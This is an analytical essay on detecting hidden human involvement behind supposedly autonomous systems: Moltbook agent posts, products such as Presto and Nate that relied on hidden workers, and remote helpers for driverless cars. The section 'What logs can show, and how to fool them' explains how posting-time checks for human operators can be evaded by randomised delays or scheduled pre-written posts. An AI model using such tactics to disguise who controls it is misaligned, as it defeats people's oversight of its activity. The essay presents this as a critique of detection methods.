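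Moltbook looks like Reddit, with communities, threads and votes. *Best Of Moltbook*, an early collection of its posts, quotes the site's line that humans were "welcome to observe". Within days, agents were claiming to be conscious, promoting a lobster-themed religion called Crustafarianism and publishing manifestos against humanity. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, called it "genuinely the most incredible sci-fi takeoff-adjacent thing" he had seen recently. 404 Media reported that some AI users had convinced themselves they were watching an uncontrolled experiment in agents talking to each other. If only agents could post, it seemed that no person had come up with the posts.

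The security company Wiz found Moltbook's database open to anyone. Its report, *Hacking Moltbook*, states that about 17,000 owners were behind the claimed 1.5 million agents, and that people could also post as "agents" by sending the site a simple web request. The database exposed every agent's login key, so anyone who found it could post as any agent and edit existing posts. Gal Nagli of Wiz told Fortune (2026) that there was no way to verify whether an agent or a person had made a post.

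None of this shows how many posts people wrote. The average owner had 88 agents and probably didn't write posts for all of them, so the ratio of agents to owners is better evidence of mass-produced accounts than of human writing.

### How the method works

Many Moltbook agents run on OpenClaw, software that the owner installs on a computer. The owner writes files describing the agent's personality and tasks, and a scheduler called the heartbeat starts the agent at set intervals. Each time, the agent reads the forum, may post or comment, and then stops until the next heartbeat. Li says that Moltbook's instructions set a minimum of four hours between visits. An agent left alone should therefore post fairly regularly, and an owner who prompts it at odd times will make its posting irregular.

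Li put each author's posts in order, leaving out comments because agents can reply to a mention at any time. The next step was to measure the gaps between posts, discard any shorter than a second as duplicates, and calculate:

coefficient of variation = standard deviation of the gaps ÷ mean gap

Four gaps of 4 hours each give a coefficient of 0. Gaps of 1, 1, 1 and 13 hours have the same mean but a coefficient of 1.3. Li classed authors below 0.5 as autonomous, those above 1.0 as human-influenced and the rest as mixed.

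The data covered 226,938 posts by 55,932 authors over fourteen days. Only 9,838 authors had the five posts Li required, so the method could not be applied to the other 82%. An earlier version of the study covered ten days and required only three posts.

| Coefficient | Li's label | Ten days, 7,807 authors | Fourteen days, 9,838 authors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | Autonomous | 26.5% | 15.3% |
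| 0.5 to 1.0 | Mixed | 36.6% | 29.9% |
| Above 1.0 | Human-influenced | 36.9% | 54.8% |

10a Labs (2026) cites the result in *When Agents Talk* as an estimate that a majority of active accounts may involve human influence.

### What else makes posting irregular

The cut-off at 1.0 doesn't separate people from machines. If posts arrive at random, with the same chance of a post in every minute, the standard deviation of the gaps between posts equals their mean, so the coefficient of variation is about 1. A program that reacts to whatever other agents happen to post could easily produce this pattern.

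People's online activity tends to be more uneven than that. *Toward Temporal Realism in City-Scale Crisis Response Simulation using LLM Agents* (2026) notes that e-mails, calls and text messages come in bursts separated by long silences. Li was therefore right to expect high coefficients from people, but machines can also have them for ordinary reasons.

An agent that wakes on a perfectly regular schedule may not post every time. If it posts with probability p at each heartbeat, the coefficient of variation of the intervals between its posts is √(1 − p). An agent that posts at half its heartbeats has a coefficient of about 0.71, which Li would classify as mixed. It would have to post at more than three-quarters of them to be classified as autonomous.

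This alone can't push an agent above 1.0, but an interruption can. Suppose a machine posts every 4 hours, and its record contains nineteen 4-hour gaps and one 44-hour gap caused by an outage. The mean gap is 120 ÷ 20 = 6 hours. The standard deviation is √[(19 × 2² + 38²) ÷ 20], or about 8.7 hours, so the coefficient is about 1.45. Li would class this machine as human-influenced, although no human intervened.

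Li reports that Moltbook was offline for about 44 hours. The published method drops gaps under a second but includes no step for dropping the outage. An agent that posted every four hours for fourteen days, except during those 44 hours, would still score about 1.02.

Switching off the owner's computer can have the same effect. If an agent posts every half-hour on a laptop that is open for eight hours a day, its coefficient is about 2.6. *Let There Be Claws* (2026) found that the 20 most active agents it examined all posted unevenly across the day, several of them mostly within a window of two to six hours. People may have been prompting these agents, or just switching their computers on and off.

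*Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) used the same coefficient and drew the opposite conclusion. Among the 100 most active agents still running after 40 days, 99 had a coefficient above 0.7, most of them well above it. The paper treats this as a sign of automation, because the agents acted in rapid bursts and then fell silent. One had a median gap of 0.012 seconds between its 58,995 actions. These results aren't directly comparable with Li's, since they include comments and cover only the busiest accounts. But they show that automated accounts can act at extremely irregular intervals. If nearly all automated accounts do, a high coefficient has a likelihood ratio close to 1 and is almost no evidence of a person.

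The heartbeat is also less certain than Li's method requires. Zerhoudi and colleagues describe instructions to check Moltbook every 30 minutes, not every four hours, and found that the site changed its instruction files six times in 40 days. Eziz (2026), in *Fast Response or Silence*, looked for a four-hour rhythm in the first week's comments and found hardly any. The result was 0.03 on a scale from 0 (activity spread evenly through the four-hour cycle) to 1 (all activity at the same point in the cycle). This doesn't rule out individual four-hour schedules, because thousands of agents starting at different times would produce no common rhythm.

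### The shutdown test

Li had no accounts with known operators and so couldn't check the labels directly. Comparing the labels with other signs of human involvement, such as promotional content or owners with no followers, didn't help much because the association was only 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1. Li therefore relied mainly on the shutdown.

According to Li, the site reset every agent's login token when it came back, so owners had to reconnect their agents by hand. Accounts that people were actively running should therefore have returned first. Of the first authors back, 87.7% had irregular posting times, compared with 36.9% of authors overall.

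The 36.9% is lower than the headline figure of 54.8% because it comes from the ten-day version. The longer period behind the headline figure gave more authors time to have a long gap. The minimum number of posts matters too, because three posts have only two gaps between them, and the coefficient of variation of two gaps can't exceed 1 (or 1.41 with the other common formula for the standard deviation). Many authors in the ten-day version therefore had little or no chance of counting as human-influenced.

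The larger problem is that the test partly guarantees its own result. Authors who came back had posted both before and after the shutdown, so each of their records has a gap at least as long as the shutdown. That gap alone would put an agent that otherwise posted exactly every four hours above 1.0. The overall figure also includes authors who joined after the restart or left before the shutdown, and who have no such gap. A large difference between the groups would therefore be likely even if nobody had prompted any of the agents. And since every agent needed its owner to reconnect it, coming back early shows that the owner was paying attention, not that the owner was writing posts.

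It is unclear whether the site was offline for the period Li describes. The stated times, 17:35 on 31 January to 13:25 on 3 February, are almost 68 hours apart, not 44. Eziz's archive has a 41.7-hour gap in comments, but the gap ends early on 2 February, more than a day before Li's restart. The archive recorded 38,166 posts during that gap, so Eziz suspects that it missed comments and that the site never fully stopped. Li's data also include 101 comments on 2 February from just four accounts. Some of the apparent shutdown may be missing data, which would raise the coefficients in the same way as a real shutdown.

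The outage can't explain all the irregularity, however, because many agents were irregular before it. When Li calculated the autonomous share over shorter periods, it fell as low as 9.2% before the shutdown and reached 47.9% after the restart. A measure that varies this much within two weeks isn't a reliable estimate of how many agents had people behind them.

### Where the viral posts came from

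Li claims that none of six viral phenomena began with a clearly autonomous agent. For each one, Li searched for the first post containing certain keywords and looked up its author's coefficient. The first authors to mention consciousness, Crustafarianism and cryptocurrency all had coefficients above 1.0. The first anti-human author scored 0.88, which is mixed. The first to use the phrase "my human" and the first to mention a secret language had posted too little to classify.

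In the summary, Li nevertheless attributes four of the six to irregular accounts. The fourth is probably the anti-human manifestos, because Li also treated a topic as human-seeded if its share of posts more than halved after the restart, and the manifestos' share fell from 0.43% to 0.14%.

The absence of an autonomous author means very little because only four authors were classified. If 15.3% of authors are autonomous, a random sample of four will include no autonomous authors about 51% of the time. The first author to use a keyword also may not have started the discussion. The keywords for consciousness included "existence" and "awareness", and the post that Li identified as the origin was about error correction in quantum computing, neuroscience and AI.

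Moltbook's instructions to every agent suggested that they "share something you helped your human with today", which is probably why the phrase "my human" spread. This explanation is the best supported, and it doesn't depend on posting times. People were responsible for the phrase, but nobody had to be present when an agent used it.

Later posts about AI agents as a group also came from a few accounts. In *Frame Entrepreneurs in an AI Agent Community*, Cha and Kim (2026) found that, in a sample of posts from April and May, 26 of 227 accounts made all the strong claims about what agents as a group were owed or what threatened them, and two accounts made 44% of those claims. Cha and Kim can't tell whether this reflects a strategy or just the prompts a few owners wrote.

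### How much human involvement counts

The label "human-influenced" covers very different kinds of involvement. One owner may type a post and have the agent publish it, another may suggest a topic, and a third may have edited the agent's personality file a week earlier. For *Looking for Something Weird to Happen*, Lai, Woemmel and colleagues (2026) interviewed 11 people recruited from the owners of agents that ran on a regular schedule. All 11 had given their agents guidance or source material, in different forms and amounts. An agent can therefore post regularly even when a human has a good deal of influence over what it writes.

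No later study seems to have checked Li's classification against accounts whose operators are known. *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform* (2026) covers 175,036 agents and says it can't determine whether a given agent is autonomous, human-directed or human-operated.

### What logs can show, and how to fool them

Logs are better evidence that software is posting than that nobody is behind it. Lewis (2026), in *Autoreflection*, used timestamps accurate to a fraction of a second to argue that no person could have been puppeteering three agents. As with the two-second refund reply, the speed of the agents' actions rules out live typing, but not a person who wrote the text or the script beforehand.

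Comparing accounts can reveal a common operator that a reader would have no reason to suspect from a single comment. Li found four accounts that together made about 32% of all comments in the ten-day data. When more than one of them commented on the same post, the median gap between their comments was 12 seconds, and nearly all their activity fell on a single day. One person running a script explains this pattern much better than four independent agents would. 10a Labs also found spam campaigns that reached about 5,000 posts in a single minute.

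An ordinary chatbot user can't make such comparisons because they see only their own conversation. The chatbot writes only in reply to the user, so the gaps between its messages mostly reflect the user's own habits. The company has logs that could show whether replies slow down when a particular shift of workers ends, or whether hundreds of conversations pause at once.

Anyone who knows that observers are checking posting times can change them. A programmer can make an agent wait for random periods between posts, much as the Italian researchers varied their robot's button presses to make it pass for human-controlled. Li argues that regularity is harder to fake because keeping to a four-hour schedule for dozens of posts would take sustained effort, but concedes that a sophisticated operator could schedule prompts. It takes little sophistication to write a week's posts on Sunday and set a scheduler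 to publish one every four hours. Li's method would give that account a coefficient of 0 and class it as autonomous, although a person had written every word.

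## Products sold as automated that relied on hidden workers

Li could not check the Moltbook labels because nobody knew who was operating the accounts. For a few commercial products, regulators, reporters or the workers themselves have recorded who did the work, so we can ask what signs customers could have noticed at the time and whether anyone discovered the hidden workers from those signs.

### Presto's drive-thru assistant

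Presto Automation, a Californian company, sells a voice assistant that takes orders at fast-food drive-thrus, including some at Checkers and Carl's Jr. The fullest account of how it worked is *Order Instituting Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2025) by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US regulator that polices what companies tell investors. Presto settled the case without admitting or denying the findings.

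Presto began installing the first version of its own technology in September 2022. An order went through four steps:

1. The customer spoke, and speech-recognition software turned the words into text.
2. The text appeared in front of a worker somewhere else, often in the Philippines or India.
3. The worker entered the order into the ordering system.
4. Software turned the confirmation into speech, which the customer heard at the drive-thru.

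Presto's software could not process an order unless a worker entered it. In June 2023, the company began testing a more advanced version that could complete some orders alone. Workers still entered about 70% of that version's orders until at least December 2023.

These workers were live operators, but customers had very little chance of noticing them. The voice was synthetic whether software or a worker had entered the order, and the worker never had to type a sentence. A worker could presumably enter a burger while the customer was still choosing a drink, so the reply wasn't necessarily slow.

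Until September 2022, Presto installed only units that ran on technology from a supplier, Hi Auto. In January 2022, a Presto executive wrote that the company would switch to its own system only when it had "nailed" the use of humans in the loop and had "comparable accuracy / latency" (latency is the delay before a response). The day before, the executive had written that accuracy was "not a major concern" with people involved and could reach 95% or more. A customer who quickly got the right order might have credited the software, but Presto was counting on people to achieve that accuracy.

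Presto's executives knew that Hi Auto's system also had some support from human agents. But the SEC found that Presto lacked a detailed understanding of how much human involvement the system needed. Presto therefore could not have told a customer how often a person was helping, even though the product carried its name.

### What the 95% counted

In five documents filed between October 2022 and May 2023, Presto said its assistant eliminated "human order taking". It also told investors that the assistant automatically completed 95% to 99% of orders at its largest customer, and that its "non-intervention" rate was consistently above 95%.

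These rates counted interventions by restaurant staff but left out the remote workers who entered orders. Suppose a restaurant using the first version took 1,000 orders, and its staff had to take over 50 of them. The non-intervention rate would be 95%, although remote workers had entered all the orders. With the version that Presto tested in 2023, the rate could also be 95% while remote workers entered about 700 of the orders.

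Even by this measure, Presto's own system averaged 85% across the restaurants using it and reached 95% or more only at some locations, according to the company's December 2023 disclosure.

Restaurant owners have good reason to care how often their staff will have to interrupt their work to take an order. Presto made this argument in an undated reply to a Bloomberg article, adding that restaurant operators do not focus on whether their supplier uses humans. Investors do have to care whether the supplier uses humans, because a company that needs a worker for every order can't expand as cheaply as one that needs only software.

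In October 2022, one Presto executive advised against telling customers about an "automation rate" because it would imply that nobody was supervising. In January 2023, another objected that Presto was giving investors the 95% figure without disclosing that the AI was "doing NONE of the work". Several other senior executives raised similar concerns.

The figures misled at least one analyst who covered Presto's shares. The analyst thought the rates included all human intervention, and learned how much the system relied on people only from a filing in November 2023.

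Presto corrected its statements in stages after learning that the SEC was investigating. In October 2023, it disclosed that off-site workers entered and corrected orders. In November, it said that more than 70% of orders needed these workers, and in December it explained that this figure applied only to the few locations testing the newer version. At most locations using its own technology, every order needed them. The Star's *AI-powered drive-thru is actually run almost entirely by humans*, published that month, drew on the filings and on changes to Presto's marketing. The SEC ordered Presto not to break the same rules again but took its poor finances into account and did not fine it.

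### Removing the remote workers

In May 2024, Presto Automation's *Presto Introduces Presto Voice™ with Pure AI for Enhanced Automated Drive-Thru Ordering* announced a version without remote workers. The software hands an order to restaurant staff only when it determines that it can't complete the order itself. In Restaurant Business' *Presto plans to improve its drive-thru AI by letting it make mistakes*, Gee Lefevre, then Presto's interim chief executive, said the company made the change because remote workers had been stepping in too often, which kept the software from handling unusual orders and learning from them. Presto warned restaurants that the new version would probably do worse at first. Lefevre later said it was performing much better than the old one, but wouldn't give exact numbers.

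If Lefevre was right, the 70% figure partly reflected how eager the workers were to help, and the software could have handled some of those orders alone. An intervention rate depends both on how good the software is and on when the company allows or requires people to step in.

Presto may still rely on human workers. An undated product page offers restaurants four arrangements. In one, remote agents enter the orders, and in another, agents watch constantly. Even under "Unsupervised AI", agents step in if problems arise. A customer who knows that a restaurant uses Presto therefore still can't tell whether a person will take the order. The voice may be an even weaker clue than before, since Presto began offering more lifelike voices in September 2025, according to Restaurant Dive.

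Other companies also advertise 95% rates, but they may be measuring something different. Arc, a rival, told Fortune (2026) that its system gets more than 95% of orders right on its own. Arc checks whether the AI completed the order without human help and whether the food matched what the customer ordered. If Arc applies this definition strictly, the first version of Presto's system would have scored 0%.

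### Nate's shopping app

Nate was a shopping app that promised to fill in online checkout forms for its users. When a customer tapped "buy" on a pair of shoes, for example, the app was supposed to choose the right size, enter the address and payment details, and place the order. Its founder, Albert Saniger, told investors that AI did this without human intervention.

The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York alleges that the true automation rate of Nate's app was "effectively zero percent" (*Tech CEO Charged In Artificial Intelligence Investment Fraud Scheme*). According to the indictment, hundreds of contractors in a Philippine call centre completed the app's purchases by hand. Combs (2025) reports that Nate also used workers in Romania (*Founder who used Filipino workers instead of AI to run app charged*). Cresta, summarising his newspaper's coverage, adds that Nate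 opened the Romanian operation after a tropical storm disrupted the Philippine one in 2021.

The SEC's *Complaint* (2025), filed in a separate civil case, alleges that when an investor asked in February 2020 how often a human had to get involved, Saniger replied that the automation succeeded 93% to 97% of the time, and more than 99% of the time for the company's target customers. People were completing virtually all the orders at the time. In June 2021, an employee messaged Saniger that the automation rate was "essentially zero". Nate began to automate a significant share of purchases only that autumn, using simple bots that worked on particular websites.

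Before investing $4 million, one firm had an employee buy something through Nate's app, and the purchase went through. But the SEC alleges that Saniger kept engineers on standby during demonstrations to make sure that test purchases succeeded. He also allegedly gave them a "VIP" list of potential investors' e-mail addresses, so that workers could quickly complete any orders those people placed later. A successful test was therefore almost no evidence that the AI worked, since Nate would have made the purchase succeed either way.

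Delays were a better cue for ordinary customers. The Information reported that workers sometimes placed orders hours after customers had tapped "buy". Saniger had told one investor that the average order took 10 seconds. An investor who opened an account under a different name and timed several purchases might have found that his claim was false.

A delay of several hours was good evidence that the app didn't work as described, and a reason to ask what was happening. It would not have proved that a person was placing the orders, because software can also queue orders or keep retrying after a failure. The VIP list would have hidden such delays from the people with the most money at stake.

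According to The Information, workers at Nate typed customers' contact and payment details into shops' websites. Like some participants in the flight-booking experiment, customers may have been more willing to give their payment details to what they thought was only software.

Many of Nate's employees also did not know how much of the work was automated. Prosecutors say that Saniger restricted access to a dashboard showing the automation rate and told employees to keep the figure secret, sometimes calling it a trade secret. In June 2022, The Information published an article that cast doubt on Nate's AI, relying on people with direct knowledge of the company's practices. After that, Nate failed to raise more money. It shut down in January 2023, having raised over $42 million.

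These are allegations, and Saniger denies the charges. MLex's *Former Nate CEO pleads not guilty to US fraud charges* (2025) reported his plea in December, along with his release on a $250,000 bond. *The First Real Test* (2026), written in June by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, describes the case as the first of its kind to head towards trial instead of a settlement. At that point, pretrial motions were due in September 2026 and a status conference was set for 5 November.

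### Assistants, receipts, phone calls and shops

Hidden workers were common behind the digital assistants of the 2010s. Bloomberg's 2016 report covered X.ai, whose trainers reviewed almost all inbound e-mails, and Clara, another service that scheduled meetings by e-mail. Workers told Bloomberg that they spent up to 12 hours a day on such tasks, and some said they looked forward to bots replacing them.

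Expensify, an app for claiming business expenses, said that its "SmartScan" technology read photographs of receipts. In 2017, a worker on Amazon's Mechanical Turk marketplace wrote on Twitter that she was looking at an Uber receipt with the passenger's full name and addresses. Expensify then admitted that people had transcribed at least some of the receipts, according to Solon's Guardian article on pseudo-AI. Customers could hardly have detected this from the results, since a correctly transcribed receipt looks the same whether a person or a program read it.

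Google Duplex, a service that telephones restaurants to book tables, had an automated voice so lifelike that people could mistake it for a human, but humans made some of the calls. When The New York Times tested the service in 2019, people in a call centre made three of the four successful bookings. A waiter who took one of the calls saw "Google Assistant" on the caller ID and marvelled at how human the voice sounded, but Google later confirmed that the caller was a person.

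Google told the newspaper that people started about 25% of calls and stepped in on about 15% of those that software started, so people took part in about 36% of calls (25% plus 15% of the remaining 75%). The waiter had noticed an excellent cue that the caller was human but, because of the caller ID, took it as a sign of impressive software.

The main disagreement about Amazon's Just Walk Out is over how much work people did. According to *Amazon Rethinks Cashier-Free Stores*, the system had 700 human reviews per 1,000 sales in mid-2022, when Amazon was aiming for between 20 and 50. An Amazon spokesperson, quoted in Outsource Accelerator's *Amazon’s checkout system relies on Indian workers for human review*, said that workers validated only "a small minority of shopping visits". In Retail Technology Innovation Hub's *Amazon hits back at media reports*, the company argues that human reviewers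 are common in any AI system that needs to be accurate.

Both figures could be accurate. Amazon was replying in 2024 and may have improved the system by then. The two sides may also have counted different things. If 100 out of 1,000 sales each needed seven reviews, workers would have done 700 reviews per 1,000 sales but checked only 10% of those sales. Neither side has published enough detail to settle the question.

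The Information published its original story in May 2023, but it didn't go viral until April 2024. The publication complained that online media had distorted the story. Many people had taken it to mean that workers watched shoppers live.

Workers have also written messages for services that simulate intimacy. In *The Emotional Labor Behind AI Intimacy*, Michael Geoffrey Asia, a data worker in Kenya, describes chatting with lonely people under invented identities. It is unclear who the platforms told these people they were talking to, so the account is weaker evidence of people posing as an AI than the other cases are. Any customers who thought they were confiding in software didn't know that a person was reading and answering their messages.

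### Builder.ai and the 700 engineers

Stories about hidden workers can be false. When the British start-up Builder.ai collapsed in 2025, news outlets around the world reported that its AI assistant, Natasha, had been 700 engineers in India. Former Builder.ai engineers disputed this in The Pragmatic Engineer's *Builder.ai did not “fake AI with 700 engineers”*.

According to them, about 15 engineers had built a working code generator that used OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude language models. It planned a task, wrote tests and code, and submitted the code for review only if the tests passed. Separately, Builder.ai used between 500 and 1,000 outsourced developers in several countries to build apps for clients. It sold their work as a service alongside Natasha, so the developers were not pretending to be the AI. The figure of 700 probably came from the number of these developers.

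The Financial Times traced the claim to a post on X by a self-described crypto enthusiast with no history of reporting. A newsletter writer then shared it with over 500,000 followers on LinkedIn. The Pragmatic Engineer had also repeated the claim, then corrected it after talking to former employees.

The Pragmatic Engineer also argues that developers writing code by hand would take 10 to 30 minutes to reply, too long for any user to believe that this was a working AI. If the company offered them a bonus for finishing within three minutes, they would use a language model, and the company might as well connect customers directly to the model.

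This is a good argument that the scheme would have been pointless by 2024, but it doesn't show that users would have noticed. Natasha took a few minutes to generate code, so a reply after three minutes could have come from the software or from a developer using a language model. Nate stayed in business for years while some of its customers waited hours, although they were waiting for an order to go through, not for a chat reply.

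The former employees' account is stronger evidence because they described how the system worked and which tools it used. They had a reason to defend the system, since they feared the story would damage their careers, but the people spreading the claim had no comparable evidence.

The claim may have seemed plausible because the Wall Street Journal had reported in 2019 that Builder.ai, then called Engineer.ai, was exaggerating its use of AI. The serious allegations against the company in 2025 were about its accounts. It had told investors that it expected revenue of $220 million in 2024, then cut the figure to about $55 million. People who knew it was in trouble for misleading investors could easily believe that it had also faked its product.

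### Who found the hidden workers

| Product | Claim made | What people did | Share of work | How it came to light | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Presto | No human order taking | Entered orders | All at first, then about 70% in a pilot | Filings made after the SEC began investigating | Strong: SEC findings and internal messages |
| Nate | AI completed purchases | Filled in checkout forms | Virtually all until autumn 2021 | Insiders, a reporter, then prosecutors | Fairly strong, but not yet proved in court |
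| Just Walk Out | Automatic checkout | Labelled videos and checked sales | Disputed | Reporting by The Information | Good that people checked sales, weak on how many |
| X.ai | AI scheduled meetings | Reviewed e-mails | Almost all inbound e-mails | Workers and a reporter | Moderate |
| Expensify | Software read receipts | Transcribed receipts | Unknown | A worker's tweet | Strong: the company admitted it |
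| Google Duplex | Software made phone calls | Made calls or took over | About 36% of calls | Reporters' tests | Strong: Google gave the figures |
| AI companions | Unclear | Wrote intimate messages | Unknown | A worker's account | Weak |
| Builder.ai | AI helped build apps | Built apps for clients, as advertised | No good evidence of people posing as the AI | A false post on X | Former engineers deny the claim |

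Apart from Builder.ai, none of these seven cases seems to have come to light because customers recognised a person from the replies. Duplex comes closest, but the reporters were testing the service and needed Google to confirm who had called. In most of the other cases, the information came from people who had done the work or seen the company's internal records.

Even a random sample of seven cases would be too small to show that users never expose hidden workers. If users exposed a third of all cases, a random sample of seven would still include none of those about 6% of the time.

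The sample is also far from random. We know about these cases because somebody could prove that people were involved, which customers can rarely do. If drive-thru customers were as suspicious as the users of Khadpe and colleagues' travel bot, 8.5% would have suspected that a person was involved, but they would have had no way to check and probably no reason to tell a reporter. Some reporters may have started investigating because a customer complained. The record shows who supplied the proof, which is easier to document than who first noticed.

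Companies that hid their workers successfully are missing from the table, as are small ones that failed before anyone took an interest. Presto and Nate had raised tens of millions of dollars from investors, which gave regulators a reason to examine them. Users therefore can't infer from the table how common hidden workers are. They also can't infer whether hidden workers usually do nearly all the work, since a product in which people handle 2% of requests is much less newsworthy.

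### Is it just prototyping?

Companies often defend hidden work as an ordinary way to develop a product. A start-up can have people do the job to find out whether anyone wants the service before it spends years on software. Gregory Koberger, who runs the software company ReadMe, described this to Solon as prototyping the AI with human beings. The work can also supply training data, as in pre-automation. Presto told Bloomberg that its use of humans was "a deliberately chosen feature" and that it aimed to rely on them less over time.

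Presto's history partly supports this defence. People entered every order in the first version and about 70% in the next, and Presto then released a version that didn't need them. But Lefevre complained that workers were stopping the software from learning, which suggests that they weren't always helping to automate the job and could also make an unfinished product good enough to sell.

The product was also widely used for a prototype. The Star reported in December 2023 that Presto aimed to triple its installations to 1,200 restaurants in the following year, which implies that it already had about 400. Some of these used Hi Auto's technology. While Presto was planning this expansion, workers entered every order at most of the restaurants using its own system.

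Nate is harder to defend as prototyping. According to the SEC, engineers had repeatedly told Saniger that they had not yet developed working AI. After the article in The Information, Saniger allegedly said that people did tasks such as labelling data and checking payment risks, but helped with purchases only in certain "edge cases", according to the law firm Quinn Emanuel. That description would fit a mostly automated product with people on standby, but prosecutors say that people had been doing almost everything.

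A company may use people because its product is still a prototype, but that can't justify telling investors that no people are involved. Even Wizard-of-Oz researchers normally tell participants afterwards that a person was operating the system. Presto could have used the same workers and software while publishing separate intervention rates for restaurant staff and remote workers. Restaurants would still have learned how often their own employees had to step in, and investors would have known that people were entering the orders.

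## Remote helpers behind driverless cars and robots

In February 2026 Edward Markey, a Democratic senator from Massachusetts, sent seven driverless-car companies 14 questions about the people who help their cars from a distance. The companies were Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, which his office published on 31 March, reports that all seven use remote staff and that none would disclose how often those staff step in.

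Companies use different names for their remote helpers. Motional told Markey that it "does not utilize Remote Assistance Operators", the term in his letter, and then described employees in Las Vegas who do much the same job under the name "Remote Vehicle Assistance". A passenger who asked Motional whether it had remote operators might get a truthful "no" and wrongly conclude that nobody helps the cars remotely.

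### Advice and control

With remote advice, the software keeps driving and a person supplies information or a suggestion. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, compares its staff to the dispatchers who advise human truck drivers. Waymo's letter to the senator gives the most detail about how a request works:

1. The car's software meets an ambiguous situation and sends a request, while continuing to drive.
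2. The request goes to an available agent whom Waymo has certified for that kind of task.
3. The agent answers a question or suggests a path, for example around an obstacle.
4. The software follows the advice or rejects it, and the agent returns to a pool to wait for another car.

Waymo's remote agents wait for requests for help and don't watch the cars. The company says that they answer in "a matter of seconds" on average, and that the software usually resolves the problem before they reply. May Mobility's staff can also approve manoeuvres that the software proposes outside its pre-approved behaviour, which makes them more like a person who approves a chatbot's flagged drafts.

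With remote control, a person moves the car. Tesla is the only one of the seven whose staff may do this in ordinary service. Its letter describes this as a last resort for moving a car out of a bad position. Staff can take over only when the car is moving at 2 mph or less, and can then drive it at up to 10 mph. They can also nudge a car forwards or backwards, unlock its doors, restart its systems or change its destination.

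Waymo says it has never used remote driving, but it has built a tool that comes close to it. If a car stops in a lane on a fast road, a specially trained agent can prompt it to move onto the shoulder at 2 mph and a fixed steering angle. Waymo had not used the tool outside training when it wrote to Markey in February.

| Company | What remote staff may do | Where they work | One-way connection delay |
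|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Advise | Texas, Pennsylvania | Not given |
| May Mobility | Advise, approve manoeuvres | Michigan | 100–140 ms |
| Motional | Advise, approve plans | Nevada | 300 ms to staff, 80 ms back |
| Nuro | Advise | United States | 200 ms |
| Tesla | Advise, send commands, drive at up to 10 mph | Texas, California | Not given |
| Waymo | Advise | Arizona, Michigan, Philippines | 150 ms in the US, 250 ms abroad |
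| Zoox | Advise | United States | 333 ms at worst |

Markey's report treats these delays as a safety problem and cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. But that research concerns a person who is steering, while an adviser takes seconds to read the situation and answer, so another tenth of a second in the connection matters much less. The report acknowledges that nobody has established what delay would make remote advice dangerous.

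### What a passenger can notice

When a driverless taxi stops behind a parked lorry, waits ten seconds and pulls out around it, the passenger cannot tell from watching whether a person helped. A remote agent may have suggested the path, or the software may have been waiting for a gap in the traffic. The software may also have asked for help and then solved the problem before anyone answered.

Remote control would be almost as hard to recognise. A Tesla under remote control would come to a halt and then move at no more than 10 mph, but so would any car edging out of a parking space. If the limit works as the company describes, a Tesla travelling at 40 mph is not under remote control, though someone could still be giving it advice.

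A voice is a much better cue. Tesla's riders can ask for help and talk to an employee, and Waymo has a team that talks to riders after a collision. But hearing a person shows only that someone is on the line, not whether anyone advised the car a minute earlier.

Passengers also cannot tell whether somebody is looking at them. Waymo's agents sometimes check whether a car is occupied or clean, which presumably requires seeing inside. Motional says its staff have no access to cameras or microphones in the cabin.

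A passenger who wants to know whether a person can step in should therefore rely on the base rate. All seven companies have people available to help, so a ride without pauses is very weak evidence that nobody is on standby. But that person may not be able to help in time. Waymo says its requests for help aren't designed to help the car avoid collisions, which the software has to do alone.

### Why the companies keep the rate secret

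Markey argues that frequent help would undermine the companies' claims about autonomy. Waymo replies that the raw number of requests is "not material" to how well its software performs, because the software sends requests even when it could confidently proceed. This is a fair objection to counting requests, but Markey had also asked what proportion of sessions led a person to change the car's driving plan. That figure would leave out the requests Waymo considers unimportant, and Waymo withheld it too.

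May Mobility said that companies don't measure assistance in a standard way, so their numbers "aren't comparable and could be misleading". That is a good reason not to rank the companies by their own figures, but a regulator could solve the problem by defining what counts as assistance.

The other reasons are about who might read the answers. Waymo said that competitors could learn about its engineering progress and expansion plans, and that disclosing details of its systems' limitations would create a national security risk. Nuro mentioned security vulnerabilities and privacy. It's hard for an outsider to judge these risks, but they are mostly reasons not to publish the figures, and the companies could still give them to a regulator that kept them confidential. Waymo itself objected to sharing them in a letter that might be published without legal protection.

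Motional said that about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 involved unusual stationary obstacles, compared with about 6% now. These are shares of all interactions, so the fall shows that staff are helping with different problems, but not whether they help less often.

### What Waymo's staffing implies

Waymo did give some figures from which we can work out a limit. In February 2026 it had about 70 agents on duty at any time, roughly half of them in the Philippines, and more than 3,000 cars. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* describes the agents as "overseeing" the cars, but 70 people can't watch 3,000 cars closely. There are about 43 cars for each agent:

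3,000 cars ÷ 70 agents ≈ 43 cars per agent

3,600 seconds ÷ 43 ≈ 84 seconds of an agent's time per car per hour

Assuming each request took 30 seconds to answer and every agent was always busy, Waymo's remote agents could answer at most 8,400 requests an hour, or 2.8 per car. Waymo was also providing about 400,000 paid trips a week, or about 2,400 an hour, so the agents could answer at most about 3.5 requests per trip.

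If requests take that long, the true rate must be lower, because agents who were always busy would keep cars waiting. Some agents also have other work, such as dealing with collisions. If the agents spent a third of their time answering requests, the rate would be a little under one per car per hour. Shorter requests would raise the limit. At 10 seconds each, the agents could answer 8.4 per car per hour. The limit per car on the road would also be higher if many of the 3,000 were parked or charging.

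The staffing figure, if correct, is strong evidence that people aren't secretly driving Waymo's cars. Even if every agent drove one car full-time, more than 2,900 cars would still have no one driving them. But the figure doesn't show that the cars rarely need help, because agents could be answering one request every hundred trips or several on every trip.

### The school bus in Austin

All seven companies assured Markey that their software would ignore dangerous advice. His report contrasts this with an incident in Austin, Texas, in which a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus that had its stop sign extended. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates transport accidents, found that the car had relied on incorrect information from a remote assistant.

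The assurance may hold for only some kinds of advice. Waymo describes a car that delayed taking a suggested route because a cyclist was about to enter it. The car's sensors could detect the cyclist regardless of the agent's suggestion. But when the software sends a person a question because its own answer is uncertain, it may have no good way to detect a wrong reply.

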